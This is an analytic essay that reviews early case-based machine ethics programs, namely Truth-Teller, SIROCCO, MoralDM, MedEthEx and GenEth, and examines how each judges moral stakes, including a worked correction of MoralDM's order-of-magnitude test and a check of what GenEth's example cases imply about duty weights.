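A committee that adopted Horty's rules would still have to list the factors in every new case and decide which old cases bear on it. From the mid-1990s, a few researchers wrote programs to do part of this work for moral dilemmas. Truth-Teller compares two dilemmas about honesty, SIROCCO finds past decisions and rules that bear on an engineer's problem, and MoralDM chooses whether to sacrifice a few people to save more. All three predate language models, so people had to translate each case into logical notation, by hand or with a computer's help, before a program could use it.

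MoralDM deserves the closest look because it contains an order-of-magnitude test, which the hospital committee would need to check its five grades of stakes.

### A lawyer, a coach and a murderer

McLaren and Ashley wrote Truth-Teller, a program that compares pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. In one dilemma, Victor, a young lawyer, must decide whether to tell a client that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction the client needs. In another, Terry, a Little League coach, discovers halfway through the season that his star player, Sammie, is three months too old to play, and must decide whether to ignore it.

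Someone first has to enter each story as a network that lists the people involved, how they are related, what the decision-maker could do, and the reasons for each option. The program has a catalogue of about 80 relationships, such as those between relatives or between a seller and a customer. It also has a catalogue of reasons, all of which fall under fairness, truthfulness, producing benefit or avoiding harm.

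Truth-Teller begins by aligning the reasons in the two cases. Victor's client has a right to know about his inexperience, and the other teams have a right to a game played by the rules. These reasons differ, but both come under fairness, so the program pairs them. Terry also has a reason that Victor lacks, which is to set the children an example of honesty.

The program then qualifies the reasons by labelling what makes each one stronger or weaker. A client trusts his lawyer more than one team trusts another team's coach, and the lawyer owes him more, so the fairness reason is stronger in Victor's case. Other labels record whether a reason is altruistic, whether an ethical principle supports it, and how critical the consequences are. Finally, the program selects the similarities and differences worth mentioning and turns them into English.

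The resulting text gives one argument that Victor has the stronger case for honesty and another that Terry does. Like HYPO, Truth-Teller doesn't choose between them. The argument for Victor rests on his client's trust. The argument for Terry rests on the example he would set, on how little his team probably gains from an overage player, and on his motives, which are all principled and unselfish. Victor, by contrast, might confess his inexperience partly to earn goodwill and future business.

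The program has a rule for comparing two reasons. One reason is stronger than another if its consequences are more critical, or if it is stronger on at least one of trust, duty, altruism and principle and weaker on none. The comparison on these four labels is an a fortiori argument much like Horty's result model, and it does not let a large advantage in trust make up for a small disadvantage in duty. Criticality can decide the comparison without the other labels, which gives stakes a special place in the program.

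Truth-Teller's most interesting output for judging stakes compares Victor with a man called Josh. Josh meets a murderer whose picture he has seen in the newspaper. The man has killed two of his three ex-wives and asks Josh where to find the third, who is Josh's neighbour. The output describes the consequences of Josh's decision as "life critical" and Victor's reasons as "far less critical", and concludes that the two dilemmas are "difficult to compare".

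McLaren and Ashley designed Truth-Teller to stop comparing two cases when their stakes differ greatly. That makes sense if the aim is to find out whose duty to be honest is stronger, since Victor's worries about disclosure don't help Josh decide what to say to a murderer. But Josh's case clearly has higher stakes than Victor's, and the hospital consultant with one hour left needed only that kind of comparison. Truth-Teller has all the information it needs to rank Josh's case above Victor's, and its output nearly does so.

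The program also depends on people to tell it how critical the consequences are. It assigns "average" criticality if the story doesn't mention critical consequences. Victor's story doesn't include the purpose of the transaction, and the client might lose his house because of an error in it. This default is harmless in a program that compares short written stories, but an agent that used it in unfamiliar situations would treat every unmentioned danger as ordinary.

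Five ethicists, including Carson Strong, graded the program's comparisons from 1 to 10, as they would grade short answers by undergraduates. They saw twenty comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, mixed with two written by a graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor. They knew that some texts were by people but not which ones. In a separate test, they graded five texts that compared Victor with five other people.

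| Average grade | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 20 random pairs | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Two human writers | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Program, Victor against five others | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

Two of the program's texts got higher grades than the weaker human text on all three counts. But two human texts are far too few to show how well people do at this task, and they compared different cases from the program's. Several ethicists complained that the program's texts included no "what if" questions. Some also doubted its more abstract pairings, such as treating professional status and financial gain as the same kind of reason because both produce benefit.

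### Finding the relevant rule

McLaren's next program, SIROCCO (System for Intelligent Retrieval of Operationalized Cases and Codes), has the more modest purpose of helping people analyse problems in engineering ethics. *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* (McLaren, 2003) starts from the difficulty of applying abstract principles to concrete facts. For example, a code of conduct may require engineers to put public safety first, but nobody can define "safety" precisely enough for a computer to deduce whether the rule covers an engineer who keeps quiet about a cracked beam.

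Experts who decide such cases do connect the rule to the facts, though. They might write that the engineer broke the rule because he knew about the crack and that people used the building, but told only his employer. McLaren analysed a large set of professional ethics decisions and stored the connections that the experts had made. Together, these connections define a principle by its instances instead of by a formula. SIROCCO uses them to predict which code provisions and earlier cases are relevant to a new problem.

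McLaren found that the complete SIROCCO did better than both a version without these stored connections and a program that only searched the full text of the cases. Experts' explanations therefore contain information about relevance that a search for similar wording misses. This partly solves the problem of finding which similarities count, because SIROCCO can identify some of the relevant ones from past decisions without a general theory of why they matter.

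SIROCCO's users must reach their own verdict and judge the stakes themselves. The program could direct an engineer to the code's rule on public safety for either a loose handrail or a bridge about to collapse, but the engineer would still have to recognize that the handrail can wait a few days.

### The convoy and the factory

MoralDM produces verdicts. *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) presents it as a model of how people choose, so an answer counts as correct when it matches what most participants in an experiment said. The paper's main example, from the psychologists Ritov and Baron, is a convoy taking food to a refugee camp during a famine. Sending the convoy to a second, larger camp instead would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die.

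Most participants would not divert the convoy. Psychologists attribute such answers to sacred, or protected, values, which people refuse to trade off whatever the consequences. Someone who holds life sacred in this sense objects to causing a hundred deaths by diverting the convoy and pays less attention to how many lives the diversion would save.

The researchers rewrite each dilemma in simplified English. A language program then generates possible logical translations, and the researchers pick the right reading where a sentence is ambiguous. They use this process partly to avoid tailoring each description to the answer they want. MoralDM also has a store of 1.2 million facts about everyday life and a list of values to treat as sacred.

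One part of the program applies rules. It chooses the option with the best total outcome if no sacred value is involved or if the outcomes differ by orders of magnitude. Otherwise, it rejects any option that violates the sacred value. These rules are plausible, since a person who would not cause one death to prevent ten might well cause one to prevent a million.

Another part of MoralDM reasons by analogy, using a program called the Structure-Mapping Engine, which implements a theory that the psychologist Dedre Gentner published in 1983. According to Gentner, a good analogy depends on structural similarity, or likeness in how the parts of each case relate to each other, such as who does what to whom. It depends much less on surface similarity, or likeness in objects, setting and wording.

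Dehghani's (2009) doctoral thesis, *A Cognitive Model of Recognition-Based Moral Decision Making*, shows how this works for the convoy. In one stored case, an office funds a factory with 50 workers. Moving the money to another factory would save 500 jobs there, but the first 50 workers would lose theirs. MoralDM has already decided to leave the money where it is.

The engine pairs moving the money with diverting the convoy, because each act saves a larger group and harms a smaller one. It gives more weight to pairings that fit into a deep network of relations, especially causal ones, and scores the whole match. Then it finds anything in the stored case that the new one lacks and copies it across. The stored case contains a decision to do nothing, so the engine infers that the convoy should continue to the first camp.

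In the thesis, MoralDM accepts this inference only if the match score exceeds a threshold, the outcomes in both cases stand in the same order-of-magnitude relation, and the intentions behind the two choices match in moral value. The convoy and the factory scored 0.474, just above the threshold of 0.45. Dehghani had chosen the threshold by trying several values on four of the dilemmas he later used to test the program, so the tests are somewhat easier to pass than they look.

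The factory case may be a reasonable guide to what people will say about the convoy, but it is no guide to the stakes. The factory decision puts at most a few hundred people out of work, while the convoy decision leaves at least a hundred dead. MoralDM isn't designed to detect this difference, because its order-of-magnitude relation compares the two outcomes *within* a case. The ratio of ten dollars to a hundred is the same as the ratio of ten cities to a hundred. To compare stakes, the program would have to compare the amounts in one case with those in the other.

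### Checking the order-of-magnitude test

Even within one case, the test does not work as described. Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, in *Order of Magnitude Reasoning in Modeling Moral Decision-Making*, a workshop paper on the same program, define three relations between numbers A and B, with a parameter k that can be anything from 0 to 1:

- Almost equal: |A − B| ≤ k × max(|A|, |B|)
- Greater than: |A| ≤ k × |B|
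- Orders of magnitude different: |A − B| > k × max(|A|, |B|)

With k at 0.2, for example, 90 and 100 are almost equal, because the gap of 10 is less than a fifth of the larger number. But 50 and 100 count as "orders of magnitude different", though one is only twice the other. Every pair falls into one of these two categories, because each condition is the negation of the other. "Greater than" can hold alongside either, so it is not a middle category.

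The program calculates a new k for each case. It starts with k = 1 − |a/b|, where a and b are the amounts it is comparing. If the case involves a sacred value, the program adds a correction, ε, which makes it less sensitive to numbers. Otherwise, it subtracts ε. The correction is k/(1 − k) when k is below ½ and (1 − k)/k otherwise.

The two 2008 papers and the thesis give the same calculation for the convoy. Diverting it has a utility of 900, because 1,000 people live and 100 die, and doing nothing has a utility of −900. So k starts at 1 − |900/−900| = 0. The texts then set ε to 1, raise k to 1 on the grounds that life is sacred, and report that the two utilities are almost equal.

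Neither of the last two steps follows from the rules. When k is 0, the formula makes ε equal to 0, not 1. Even if k were 1, the largest gap that counts as almost equal would be 900, and the gap between 900 and −900 is 1,800. The correct result is "orders of magnitude different" for every permitted value of k, because k would have to be at least 2 for the two values to count as almost equal.

The mistake matters because MoralDM handles a sacred value differently when the outcomes are orders of magnitude apart. It would then choose the option with the best total and send the convoy to the second camp, the opposite of what most participants chose and of what the papers report.

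The program's rules, printed in an appendix to the thesis, compare the 100 people the order kills with the 1,000 it saves, rather than comparing the utilities of acting and doing nothing. These rules give the reported answer if the program ignores the minus sign they put in front of deaths.

| | Sums printed in the text | Rules in the appendix, signs ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Amounts compared | 900 and −900 | 100 and 1,000 |
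| k at the start | 0 | 0.9 |
| ε by the formula | 0 | 0.11 |
| k after adding ε | 0 (the text has 1) | 1.01 |
| Largest gap that is "almost equal" | 0 (900 if k is 1) | 1,011 |
| Actual gap | 1,800 | 900 |
| Result | Orders of magnitude different | Almost equal |

So the program may well have produced the verdicts that Dehghani and colleagues report, and the worked example may simply describe it wrongly. (The corrected k is slightly above its supposed maximum of 1, but capping it at 1 gives the same result.)

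A deeper problem with the appendix rules is that they start every case exactly on the borderline between "almost equal" and "orders of magnitude different". Suppose an act kills a number of people, a, and saves a larger number, b. The program sets k to 1 − a/b. The gap between the numbers, b − a, therefore equals k × b, which is the largest gap that counts as almost equal. This holds whether the act kills 100 to save 1,000 or kills one to save a million. Any increase in k leaves the outcomes "almost equal", and any decrease makes them "orders of magnitude different".

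The result therefore depends on whether the case involves a sacred value, with a further adjustment for how the harm comes about. The size of the gap makes no difference. Once there is a sacred value, the appendix rules never bring k below its starting point, so the outcomes always count as almost equal. The program would then never reach its most interesting rule, which lets enormous stakes override a sacred value.

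When an act causes harm indirectly, the program becomes less sensitive to numbers in the workshop paper but more sensitive in the later conference paper, *An Integrated Reasoning Approach*. This discrepancy doesn't affect the convoy dilemma, because the authors find no relevant causal difference between its two options.

The three relations could still be useful if k were fixed in advance. With k at 0.9, two positive amounts would count as orders of magnitude different only when one was more than ten times the other. The same test could then compare cases, and would place a danger to 1,000 lives far above a danger to 20. Comparing lives with jobs would still require a common unit, and MoralDM has none. It counts the people affected, so a person who loses a job counts as one unit of harm, just like a person who dies.

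### How well MoralDM predicted people

Dehghani and colleagues first tested MoralDM on eight dilemmas from two psychological studies. The complete program matched the majority of participants on all eight, and the analogy module alone matched them on five. The module was bound to miss one because it started without any stored cases, and it missed two others because no stored case had a similar causal structure. In one of those two, a torpedo is about to kill six soldiers, and destroying it would kill three others.

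MoralDM matched the majority's choice in all eight dilemmas, and the paper reports that this result is very unlikely to be luck. But in every one of these dilemmas, most participants preferred the option with the worse total outcome, so a one-line program that always picked that option would also have scored eight out of eight. The test shows that MoralDM can reproduce this pattern, but not that it can predict when people will depart from it.

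A second test used twelve dilemmas from Ritov and Baron. The language program could not translate eight of them, so the researchers encoded those by hand. MoralDM got eleven of the twelve right. Analogy alone also got eleven, while the rules alone got eight. The rules failed on a dilemma about Israeli settlements because the program had no information that Israelis might hold the land sacred. The analogy module could still answer dilemmas like this by matching them with others, such as one about a nature reserve.

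This is better evidence for reasoning from cases, because the analogies filled gaps that the programmers had left in the rules. Casuists hope that cases will help people in the same way when their principles do not cover a new problem. According to the thesis, though, cost-benefit analysis correctly predicted people's answers in none of the twelve dilemmas, so a program that always chose the option with the worse total would have beaten MoralDM here too.

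The researchers also tested whether the analogy module improves with experience. From the eight dilemmas in the first test, they built every library containing between one and seven of them, or 2⁸ − 2 = 254 libraries. With each library, they ran the module on the dilemmas left out. The eight single-case libraries, for instance, each left seven dilemmas to solve, or 56 in all.

As the libraries grew, the module answered more often and gave more correct answers. The correlation between library size and correct answers was 0.97. But errors also rose from 18% to 25% of all decisions, a change too small to distinguish from chance. With seven stored cases there are only eight decisions, so 25% means two mistakes.

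The 254 libraries make the experiment look bigger than it is, because all of them draw on the same eight dilemmas. A larger library mostly led the program to answer where it had previously given no answer, and mistakes were no less common. This is a practical concern because an unsupervised agent that has no answer can at least ask someone for help.

### Whose verdicts go into the library

Which answer counts as correct also depends on whom the researchers ask. Dehghani put four of Ritov and Baron's dilemmas to 270 people in Iran. About two-thirds held human life sacred, and 79% of those who did still chose to divert the convoy. Many explained that sacrificing a smaller group is justified if it saves a larger one.

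Dehghani gave MoralDM a rule permitting sacrifice in cultures that admire it, and the program then matched the Iranian majority on all four dilemmas. Since he wrote the rule after seeing the answers, the match shows that the program is easy to adapt but doesn't show that it can predict what another culture will think. The Iranian answers are also evidence against the idea that sacred values make people ignore numbers, because these participants regarded every life as sacred and still thought that saving 1,000 was worth losing 100.

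Dehghani suspected that people learn such attitudes from the stories they grow up with. In one Iranian story, Pourya Vali, the most famous wrestler of his time, overhears his young opponent's mother praying on the morning of their match. She is praying for her son to win and buy a house with the prize money, so Pourya Vali loses on purpose.

To see when people apply the story to a new situation, Dehghani changed parts of it. In one version, the champion plays table tennis and the young man needs the prize to get married. In another, the champion is still a wrestler, but the prize will buy the mother expensive new clothes. Dehghani regarded table tennis as a surface change and the clothes as a structural one. He found that access to a story with a similar structure best explained the differences in people's answers, both between versions and between Iranians and Americans.

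A house and a new wardrobe differ mainly in how much the person who loses one needs it. If Dehghani is right to call this difference part of the structure, people may already consider stakes when deciding whether a familiar story applies. MoralDM's test for sacred values would not detect this difference, since neither houses nor clothes are sacred.

### Right answers or none

Blass and Forbus (2015), in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, gave a revised MoralDM a harder test, using four pairs of dilemmas that are easy to confuse. In one pair, a bomb in a restaurant is about to kill nine guests. In the first version, someone could throw the bomb onto the patio, where it would kill one guest. In the second, someone could throw one guest onto the bomb. Most people accept throwing the bomb but not throwing the guest.

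Philosophers often explain the difference by the principle of double effect, under which a person may cause harm as a side effect of preventing something worse, but may not use the harm as the means of preventing it. The guest on the patio dies as a side effect, while the guest on the bomb dies because someone uses his body as a shield. Each dilemma in the experiment has three others that deserve the same answer and four that deserve the opposite one, including its near-twin, so always doing nothing, or always choosing the worse total, would no longer work.

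The earlier program compared every new dilemma with every stored one, which would take far too long with a large library. Blass and Forbus added a quick search that picks out up to three cases, and then ran the Structure-Mapping Engine only on those. The quick search relies on overall content, so, like human memory, it tends to retrieve cases that are similar on the surface. For example, given a dilemma about whether to throw a guest onto a bomb, it will probably find the case about throwing the bomb.

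Blass and Forbus tried to solve this by merging similar cases into generalizations. The software lines up the cases, records how often each fact occurs, and ignores facts that are too rare. If one case involves a bomb and another a runaway trolley, the generalization replaces both with an unspecified object and keeps the shared pattern of cause and effect. They compared four methods: searching only generalizations, only single cases, both together, or every case exhaustively as before.

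They also added a consistency check. If an analogy implies something that contradicts the program's existing information about the new dilemma, the program rejects the analogy and tries the next one. In this experiment, the check ruled out every wrong answer, so the program gave either the right answer or none.

Searching only generalizations was as accurate as the exhaustive search, and both were perfect with seven stored cases. Searching single cases was nearly perfect with four stored cases but only 75% accurate with seven. Blass and Forbus explain in a supplement that the search is limited to three cases at a time and one retry. With seven stored cases, the four misleading ones can crowd out the three helpful ones.

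Adding cases to a library can therefore make a program worse, even when every case is correctly resolved. Merging cases prevented this here, and resembles the casuists' use of one paradigm to stand for a whole group of cases. But the finding rests on very little evidence, because with seven stored cases there are only eight dilemmas to solve, and a 75% success rate means that the search failed on two.

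The consistency check looks very attractive for an agent that works alone, since a missing answer is usually safer than a wrong one, but it depended on information that the researchers supplied. Before looking for analogies, the program applies hand-written rules to each dilemma, and one of these determines whether the harm is a means or a side effect. Each stored case also contains a justification that covers the same point. When the program matches the guest thrown onto the bomb with the guest on the patio, it infers that the harm is only a side effect. This contradicts what the rules already established, so the program discards the match.

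As Blass and Forbus say, nobody gave the program the principle of double effect. But they did give it the distinction on which the principle depends, much as Guarini gave his network the phrases "kills" and "allows to die". In an unfamiliar situation, where no rule has established the decisive fact, the check would find no contradiction and could let a misleading case through.

The new method also did better than the 2008 program, which got at most 75% of its answers right. Some of the improvement may come from differences in the dilemmas used. Blass and Forbus say both programs were tested on the same eight dilemmas, but they took theirs from one study and Dehghani and colleagues took theirs from two, so the sets cannot be identical.

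The revised program makes almost no use of numbers. Its stored bomb case includes the statement that doing nothing does not affect "significantly more people" than the alternative, although doing nothing kills nine guests and throwing the bomb kills one. A program that treats nine deaths and one death as roughly the same can still learn double effect, because that principle is about how the harm happens, but it could not learn from these cases that a bomb in a stadium matters more than one in a restaurant.

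Blass and Forbus call their results preliminary and note that all eight dilemmas concern one principle. A library for judging stakes would also have to cover lies, injuries, debts and infections, and nobody has tested whether the quick search would still find a useful case among thousands of such varied cases. The program also relied on people to supply consequences. In a dilemma where a trolley hits a bus, Blass and Forbus had to add by hand that the passengers die. An agent that missed that fact would misjudge the stakes however good its library was. Later programs such as GenEth still need people to describe each case, but they learn from resolved cases how much each feature counts.

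## Learning thresholds and weights from resolved cases

MoralDM consults its stored cases for each new dilemma. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, instead derive general principles from cases with agreed verdicts. Their programs apply these principles to new dilemmas and keep the cases mainly to help explain the answers. The principles consist of thresholds, such as how much harm justifies pressing a patient who has said no.

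Anderson, Anderson and Armen describe their first program, Jeremy, in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006). Jeremy needed no cases because it implemented Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. A user estimated how much pleasure or displeasure each action would bring each person, from 2 to −2, and how likely this was (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). The program multiplied the two numbers, added up the products for each action and recommended the action with the highest total.

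The Andersons gave up on utilitarianism because it can permit killing one person to save five. They turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought that people have several duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, and that any of them can give way to a stronger one. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger in a given situation. The Andersons worried that this lets people rationalize whatever they feel like doing, so they looked for a decision procedure in cases that ethicists agree on.

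### A patient who refuses treatment

The program MedEthEx handles a single type of dilemma, in which a competent adult refuses a treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change his mind. It scores each action on three duties: avoiding harm, benefiting the patient and respecting his autonomy. Scores range from −2 for a serious violation to 2 for full satisfaction. Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores 2 on autonomy if the patient's decision is fully autonomous, and 1 if something such as false information or depression has distorted it.

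Harm and benefit each have three levels, and the decision either is or isn't fully autonomous, which makes 18 combinations. The team trained MedEthEx on four of them, taking the right answers from their own ethicist and from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. The numbers below are the right action's scores minus the wrong action's.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Right action | Avoiding harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
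|---|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would probably save his life, for long-standing religious reasons | Accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| A drug that would ease a passing virus, because of false rumours about its safety | Accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | Try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Simple surgery on a large facial growth, because he is resigned to being an outcast | Try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

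From these four cases, MedEthEx learned that the worker should try again if the decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would lead to any harm or to the loss of a large benefit. Otherwise, she should accept it. This rule also covers the other 14 combinations.

Anderson and colleagues think the rule supports Ross's view that avoiding harm matters more than doing good, since a little harm is enough to justify trying again but a small lost benefit is not. The four cases don't show this by themselves, because the cancer patient stands to lose a benefit as well as suffer harm, and no patient faces harm without a lost benefit. The program extended the rule to cover harm alone because it is designed to choose rules that restrict as few duties as possible.

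MedEthEx gives verdicts, but the stakes affect its scores. The team combined the intensity of a harm or benefit, its duration and the number of people affected into one level for each duty. A health worker could use those levels as a rough guide to the stakes, but not the program's answer, which is "accept" both for the man who may die and for the man with a passing virus.

### Two drivers and a growing principle

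The designers of MedEthEx chose its duties and scales in advance. GenEth, its successor, starts with neither and builds both from cases that an ethicist enters. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) illustrates the system with a car that must decide whether to take over from its driver.

In GenEth, an action is a list of degrees to which it satisfies or violates each duty. A case is the difference between two actions, with the worse one subtracted from the better. The principle is a set of alternatives, each of which lists a minimum difference for every duty. With m duties and n alternatives, action a₁ is preferable to a₂ if

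(Δd₁ ≥ v₁,₁ and … and Δdₘ ≥ v₁,ₘ) or … or (Δd₁ ≥ vₙ,₁ and … and Δdₘ ≥ vₙ,ₘ),

where Δd is the difference on a duty and v is the minimum. Meeting every minimum in one alternative is enough.

Suppose there is an object ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. The car should not take control. The ethicist names three duties: preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. Taking control scores (1, −1, −1) on these duties, and not taking control scores (1, −1, 1). The case is the second set of scores minus the first, which is (0, 0, 2).

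GenEth then works as follows:

1. It reverses the case to get (0, 0, −2), which the principle must reject.
2. It sets every minimum to −2, the lowest possible difference, so that the principle accepts everything.
3. It raises the minimums until the principle rejects the reversed case. Raising the one for autonomy to −1 is enough.

Next, the ethicist enters a case in which a driver drifts in and out of his lane with nothing ahead. The car should take over, and the case is represented as (0, 2, −2). The existing principle wrongly rejects this case and accepts its reverse, (0, −2, 2), so GenEth restarts with every minimum at −2.

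Raising the minimums for lane and autonomy to −1 removes both reversed cases, but it also removes the drifting driver. GenEth keeps this alternative for the driver who changed lanes and adds another for the one who drifts. It has to raise the lane minimum to 1 in the new alternative, because at 0 the alternative would still accept the reverse of the lane change, in which the two actions are equally good at staying in lane.

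| Case | Should the principle accept it? | Lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1 | Lane ≥ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change (0, 0, 2) | Yes | Accepts | Rejects |
| Lane change reversed (0, 0, −2) | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| Drifting (0, 2, −2) | Yes | Rejects | Accepts |
| Drifting reversed (0, −2, 2) | No | Rejects | Rejects |

The principle now gets all four cases right, but it is still too loose. If two actions are exactly alike, every difference is 0, and the first alternative makes each action preferable to the other. Anderson and Anderson's *GENETH*, an earlier paper on the program, gives a similar example to explain why the program's answers to untested cases are only provisional. The ethicist can correct such mistakes by adding cases.

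### When two cases contradict each other

The earlier paper also shows how GenEth acquires its duties and scales. In its example, a machine reminds a patient to take his medicine and must decide whether to notify an overseer if he refuses. The ethicist says the machine should notify the overseer if missing the dose would harm the patient, but not if the medicine would only make him slightly more comfortable.

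So far, the ethicist has named only harm and benefit. Notifying is better for the patient's comfort and no worse in any other recorded way, so nothing recorded in GenEth supports staying silent. The program prompts the ethicist for another relevant consideration, and the ethicist adds respect for autonomy.

The ethicist then enters a patient whose debilitating symptoms would vanish if he took his medicine, a case in which the machine should notify. But so far a benefit can only score 1 or −1, so this case scores the same as that of the patient who would be slightly more comfortable. GenEth reports a contradiction and prompts the ethicist to change a verdict or find a difference between the cases. He widens the scale for benefit to run from −2 to 2.

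In the last case, the medicine would again bring only a small benefit, but the patient doesn't respond when reminded. The ethicist thinks the machine should notify the overseer. This contradicts the verdict on the patient who refused medicine with a small benefit. A wider scale wouldn't resolve the contradiction because the benefit is the same in both cases, so the ethicist adds a new feature, interaction, which is missing when the patient is silent.

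GenEth offers a practical response to the problem of deciding which similarities count. It has no theory of relevance, but it can detect when the recorded features don't explain the verdicts. A person still has to find the explanation. If the ethicist said that one patient refused on a Tuesday, the program could resolve the contradiction by adding the day of the week to its list of features, even though the day is morally irrelevant.

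The wider scale for benefit is also the closest GenEth comes to learning about stakes. It learned to separate slight comfort from the end of debilitating symptoms because the two led to different verdicts. But once a benefit is large enough to justify notifying, one a hundred times larger leads to the same verdict, so nothing leads GenEth to distinguish them.

### What six cases imply about weights

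The 2014 paper has six driving cases. A weighted sum that agrees with all of them must give the better action in each case the higher total, so each case puts an inequality on the weights. The weights are C for preventing a collision, L for staying in lane, A for autonomy, S for keeping to the speed limit and H for preventing imminent harm to people. The Andersons don't make this calculation themselves, but it uses their numbers.

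| What the driver is doing | What the car should do | Difference (C, L, A, S, H) | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing to a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave him alone | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) | A > 0 |
| Drifting in and out of his lane | Take over | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) | L > A |
| Speeding to hospital with a passenger | Leave him alone | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) | A + H > S |
| Braking for a hay bale with a vehicle close behind | Take over | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) | C + 4H > 2A |
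| Speeding greatly for no apparent reason | Take over | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) | 2S > A |
| About to hit a person, without braking | Take over | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) | H > A |

The weights 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, in the order C, L, A, S, H, satisfy all six requirements, but so do many others. For example, if A is 1 and H is 2, S can be anything between 0.5 and 3. If the weight on collisions can't be negative, the hay bale case adds no constraint once H exceeds A, so that weight could be 0 or 1,000.

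The range of possible weights matters when a new case involves a conflict between two duties that never conflicted in the old cases. Suppose a car can avoid a pedestrian only by crossing a lane marking. The car should swerve if L is 2 and H is 3, but stay in its lane and hit him if L is 3 and H is 2. Both sets of weights agree with all six cases. Nearly everyone would say the car should swerve, and adding that verdict as a seventh case would require H to exceed L but leave open by how much.

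GenEth's own principle has the same gap. After six cases, it consists of five alternative conditions. An action can satisfy one just by being better at staying in lane, and another just by being better at preventing imminent harm. The principle therefore makes swerving and staying in lane each preferable to the other. The Andersons say that more cases would refine the principle. That refinement is needed because machines are meant to use such principles to sort their possible actions, and Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) have put the method into a real eldercare robot.

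Sometimes no set of weights fits every case. The Andersons say they proved that a weighted sum cannot capture how duties interact, and MedEthEx's four patients are enough to show the difficulty. Let N, B and A be the weights on avoiding harm, benefit and autonomy. The virus case requires A > B, and the facial growth case requires 2B > A, so A must be positive. The cancer case requires N + B > A. But the case of the religious patient requires 3A > 4(N + B), which is impossible when A is positive and N + B is greater than A.

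This is partly a result of the scale. Accepting a fully autonomous decision scores only one point more than accepting a distorted one, although the Andersons think a fully autonomous decision should prevail even if the patient dies. If accepting a fully autonomous decision scored 6 instead of 2, the weights 11, 6 and 10 would reproduce MedEthEx's rule in all 18 combinations. The four cases therefore rule out a weighted sum of these scores, but not weighted sums in general.

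Even weights that give the right verdicts may be useless for judging stakes. With the scale changed in this way, accepting the religious patient's refusal wins by 2 points, and accepting the refusal of the man with the virus wins by 8. The religious patient's margin is small because two very weighty considerations, his life and his control over his own body, nearly cancel out. Anyone who used the margin to measure stakes would wrongly conclude that the virus case had higher stakes.

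The scores in the driving cases can mislead too. The Andersons give the hay bale a difference of 4 on preventing harm and the person about to be hit a difference of only 2. Either number is large enough for the car to take over, so the verdicts would give an ethicist no reason to correct them. But a collision over a hay bale is surely not twice as serious as running someone down. To learn stakes from cases, the Andersons would have to ask ethicists which situation has more at stake, and by roughly how much, and use the answers to constrain the numbers.

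### Five ethicists and 28 questions

The Andersons tested GenEth by comparing its answers with those of five ethicists, one of whom worked on the project. Each ethicist answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Their answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 cases, or about 88%. On every question, a majority of the ethicists agreed with the program.

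The project's own ethicist agreed with GenEth every time. Without that ethicist, the figure is 95 of 112, or about 85%. Of the 28 questions, 17 repeated cases from GenEth's training, where the program was bound to give the answer it had learned. Agreement on these questions is evidence that other ethicists share the verdicts the program started from, which the method requires. Only the other 11 questions test whether its principles extend to new cases, a small sample for four subjects.

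The ethicists disagreed most about patients who refuse treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx was made for. In 2006, the Andersons had chosen medicine partly because they thought ethicists agreed more about it than about other practical questions. By 2014, they said machines were less likely to work on such a sensitive decision anyway. None of the questions was about how much was at stake.

### Can ethicists' intuitions bear the weight?

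Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object to learning from these verdicts at all. They say that an intuition is not an argument, and that experiments have found that irrelevant details of a situation can change people's moral intuitions. They also see little point in building machines to avoid human error and then training them on human intuitions.

The Andersons answer that they rely on experts. In *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2007) describe ethics as a field that takes much study and experience, and they later credited ethicists with an expertise that comes from "thinking long and deeply about ethical matters". Hooker and Kim reply that professionals' intuitions are no better than anyone else's. Their evidence is weak, as they partly acknowledge in a footnote, because the review they cite examines whether ethicists behave consistently with their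 beliefs, not how good their intuitions are. But the Andersons' test doesn't establish expertise either, because five ethicists can share a mistake, just as the members of the national commission could have.

Hooker and Kim are more persuasive about the patient who refuses a slightly more comfortable day. The Andersons assume that notifying the overseer violates this patient's autonomy. Hooker and Kim can find no reason for this in Buchanan and Brock's book beyond the two bioethicists' opinion. On Hooker and Kim's account, violating someone's autonomy means interfering with what he plans to do, and a patient who would merely prefer the overseer not to know has no plan for the machine to interfere with. This is a narrow idea of autonomy, and many patients would reject it. But if it is right, the only recorded reason for not notifying the overseer disappears, and the verdict no longer follows.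 GenEth can trace the disagreement to the score for autonomy, but it can't settle which score is right.

They also imagine a company that uses false testimony to send an innocent manager to prison in order to raise its share price. If 10,000 stockholders benefit by one point each, they argue, the Andersons must score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001, although −2 would be enough if there were only one stockholder. This would hold if the Andersons' programs added up the scores, but they use thresholds, and MedEthEx already lets a fully autonomous refusal prevail whatever the benefit of treatment. An ethicist who anticipated the manager's case could protect her in the same way by entering it.

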